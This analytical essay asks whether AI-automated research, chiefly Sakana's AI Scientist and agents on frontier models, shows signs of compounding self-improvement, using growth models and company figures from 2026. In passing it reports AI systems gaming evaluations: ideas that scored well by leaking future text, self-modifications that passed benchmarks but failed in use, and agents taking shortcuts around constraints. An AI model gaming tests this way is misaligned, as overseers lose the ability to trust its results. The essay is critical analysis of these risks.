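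By 2026, agents had become much better at the coding. Kirgis and colleagues took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS and gave each question to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits, processors for experiments and open internet access. The agents did all the engineering without help. The original authors graded the results as they would a conference submission and rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

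The agents showed poor judgement. They tested their hypotheses on small datasets they had made or picked by hand, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their credits unspent. They had their drafts criticised by AI reviewers, who raised many of the problems that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

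Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and the graders had already answered the question in their own way. Developers have released stronger models since. Still, the result fits what happened with The AI Scientist-v2, whose developers supplied this judgement themselves when they picked the ideas and drafts.

### Do the results improve AI systems?

Nothing in the three workshop papers would help anyone build a better language model. The accepted paper reports that a training penalty did not help a small network, but the test set was too flawed to support even that conclusion.

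The first version is more relevant to this question because one of its templates trained small language models. Lu and colleagues found that it struggled to make real improvements to these models, since researchers have already optimised them heavily. Some of its ideas scored well by cheating. The code leaked information about later text into the model's input, which made that text easier to predict. One of the system's other papers reported strong results from a new component, but Lu and colleagues suspect that the component helped simply by making the model bigger. They advise readers to treat the system's papers as hints of ideas worth following up.

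A defender could reply that machine learning advances through many modest papers, so producing them inexpensively should speed up progress. This is plausible if the papers are correct, but an incorrect paper takes up researchers' time because somebody has to find the error before building on the result.

Systems that search for a better score on a fixed test provide stronger evidence. Sakana AI reports that its Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, more than doubled its score on SWE-bench, a test of real software problems. Sakana's ShinkaEvolve found a new way to balance the load between the parts of a large model. Lange and colleagues used The Agentic Scientist to produce an optimisation method that matched or beat a standard one on five of seven unseen control tasks, and a public software library now includes it. In each case a program could measure whether the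 change helped, whereas The AI Scientist-v2 chose its own questions and had no such measure of whether an answer was useful.

### Would the gains compound?

Suppose AI does all the research, so research effort accumulates at a rate proportional to the capability of AI systems, S. Let C be the effort accumulated so far, with S = C^r. Doubling S then requires C to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each doubling of S takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.4, each doubling takes about 0.82 times as long as the last, and progress speeds up. If r is 0.7, each takes about 1.35 times as long, and progress slows down even though AI keeps improving itself.

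| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 12 months | 9.8 | 8.1 | 6.6 |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16.2 | 21.7 | 29.3 |

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the same test in words. Progress accelerates if doubling the total research effort doubles the output more than once.

Chan and colleagues use a more general form, dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E^λ, in which A is the quality of AI software, E is research labour and r = λ/β. The simple model sets λ to 1 and β to 1/r. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, r is again about 1.4, but each doubling takes only 76% as long as the last, because this version assumes that researchers are each more productive in a larger workforce. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues state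 that the calculation ignores limits on computing power and data.

The values of λ and β come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central estimates of r for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of the three intervals extend below 1, where the loop would slow down. Ho and Whitfill attribute the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models. Computing power grew quickly over the years they studied, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from more hardware. But most such estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could push r up.

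None of the AI Scientist papers measures r. Measuring it requires comparing the effort put into AI research with the resulting gain in capability, and a count of generated papers reflects only effort. Ho and Whitfill measure effort by the number of publishing authors. If automated authors published large numbers of papers in a field that nobody could use, measured effort would rise, capability would stay the same and the estimate of r would fall.

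A shortage of computing power could stop the loop even if r is above 1. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), this depends on σ, a measure of how easily research labour can replace computing power. An explosion through software alone looks possible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power limits what any number of automated researchers can achieve, and an explosion would require returns so high that a constant human workforce could cause one too.

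The AI Scientist-v2 cannot help estimate σ for frontier research, because it tested its ideas on small networks in runs of at most an hour. Yamada and colleagues found, however, that its papers scored higher when it could try more experiments. If research quality depends on computing power even at this scale, the simple model's assumption that effort will grow in proportion to capability is wrong.

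### Do newer models write better papers?

In the Nature paper, Yamada and colleagues ran the AI Scientist with models released at different times and found that paper quality rose with the model's release date (p < 0.00001). They conclude that future versions will be substantially more capable.

The p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the rise in scores, but it does not show that the scores measure scientific quality. They come from the Automated Reviewer, which accepts almost half of the papers that a real conference turned down. An earlier version, running on GPT-4o, was too strict with human-written papers. Beel and colleagues gave it ten, of which human reviewers had accepted five, and it rejected nine. It also overlooked the most serious faults in the seven generated papers, including missing sections and flawed results. A newer model's papers could therefore score higher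 because the text is cleaner, even if the experiments are no sounder. Human reviewers scored only the three workshop papers, so the trend cannot be checked against human scores.

Release date is also only a rough measure of a model's ability. In the 2024 runs by Lu and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3.1 was the newest of the four models and had the lowest average score on all three topics. Those averages covered only completed papers, so the 35 of 51 ideas that GPT-4o did not finish on one topic did not lower its average.

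The direction of the trend is probably still right: better AI produces better-scoring papers. The coding errors that ended five of Beel's twelve experiments did not stop the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026. But the models improved because Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies trained better ones, without using anything the AI Scientist discovered. For AI to speed up its own development, the papers would also have to help produce better AI.

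### The developers' own plans

The developers have aimed from the start "to produce self-improving AI in a closed-loop system using open models", as Lu and colleagues wrote in 2024. They also suggested that the system could do research on its own code, significant portions of which the coding assistant Aider had already written.

In June 2026, Sakana AI set up a Recursive Self-Improvement Lab to pursue this aim. The lab plans to use models designed to work as agents to power an AI Scientist, which would then build better models of that kind. The company's plan has four phases, and automated research comes before recursive self-improvement, so by its own account the AI Scientist is a step towards it and not an example of it. The lab wants to do this with modest computing power, which assumes that good ideas can make up for limited hardware.

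In the announcement, the company reports self-modifications that passed benchmarks but failed in real use, evolutionary searches that drifted away from the conditions they were meant for, and agents that found shortcuts around their constraints. It calls these failures the central engineering problem of recursive self-improvement and promises to publish negative results. The first failure matters most for claims that improvements compound, because a loop that improved only its test scores would seem to be working until somebody used the product.

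Using an AI Scientist to refine Sakana AI's own models is still a plan, which its chief executive, David Ha, describes in the company's report on an October symposium (Sakana AI, 2026). The company is only now starting to train language models from scratch and hopes to release a first small one in spring 2027.

Two of the system's creators are pursuing the same goal elsewhere. Clune co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, and Cong Lu lists Recursive as his current affiliation in the collection of anecdotes by Dharna and colleagues. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune writes that he has lost sleep over the question. He expects the benefits, such as cures for diseases, to outweigh the risks. He believes that somebody will build self-improving AI anyway, so people who care about safety should take part. He also believes that the same methods can search automatically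 for a model's weaknesses.

This argument depends largely on the claim that the technology is inevitable, which doesn't settle how fast it should arrive. Clune also signed the paper by Chan and colleagues, which urges policymakers to develop ways to pace and constrain automated AI research. The two positions are compatible only if his company would accept such limits.

Yamada's position is hard to separate from his co-authors' because it appears in joint papers. The Agentic Scientist, the most recent, is more modest than the 2024 announcement. Yamada, a joint first author, writes with Lange and colleagues that fully autonomous research agents have a limited "ideation radius" and tend to pursue small, immediate gains.

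### What measurements from 2026 add

Evidence from the companies that build the leading models is now far more informative than the workshop paper. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that AI completed about 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in early 2026, and 26% in August. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

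Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. OpenAI says that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance, and that agents help to train, evaluate and secure its future models. These reports describe how much the companies use AI, not how much faster their research goes. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

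A more direct example of AI improving AI comes from July 2026, when OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page system card, a technical report on its models, does not mention this contribution. Outsiders depend mostly on what AI companies publish, because much of the relevant data exists only inside the companies. Chan and colleagues describe these voluntary disclosures as incomplete and uneven, and want policymakers to consider requiring standardised reports.

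Even a confirmed speed-up would not show that gains compound, because progress can accelerate whatever the value of r while AI is taking over a growing share of the work. Once AI does nearly all of it, r determines whether the acceleration continues. Chan and colleagues judged in September that productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but were probably getting close. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that new data may not settle the matter, because experts who disagree also hold different assumptions about how AI research works.

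The 2025 workshop paper adds almost nothing to a timeline estimate made today. A single acceptance gives neither a success rate nor a trend, while Anthropic's figures are flawed but do give a trend. Others also soon passed the milestone. Later in 2025, a system called Zochi had a paper accepted to the main proceedings of ACL, a leading language-processing conference, though people helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. The workshop paper is still useful as a lower bound on what AI could do by early 2025, when models released in 2024 could already carry a small project from idea to manuscript. Anyone who had forecast that this was many years away had reason to shorten their timeline then.
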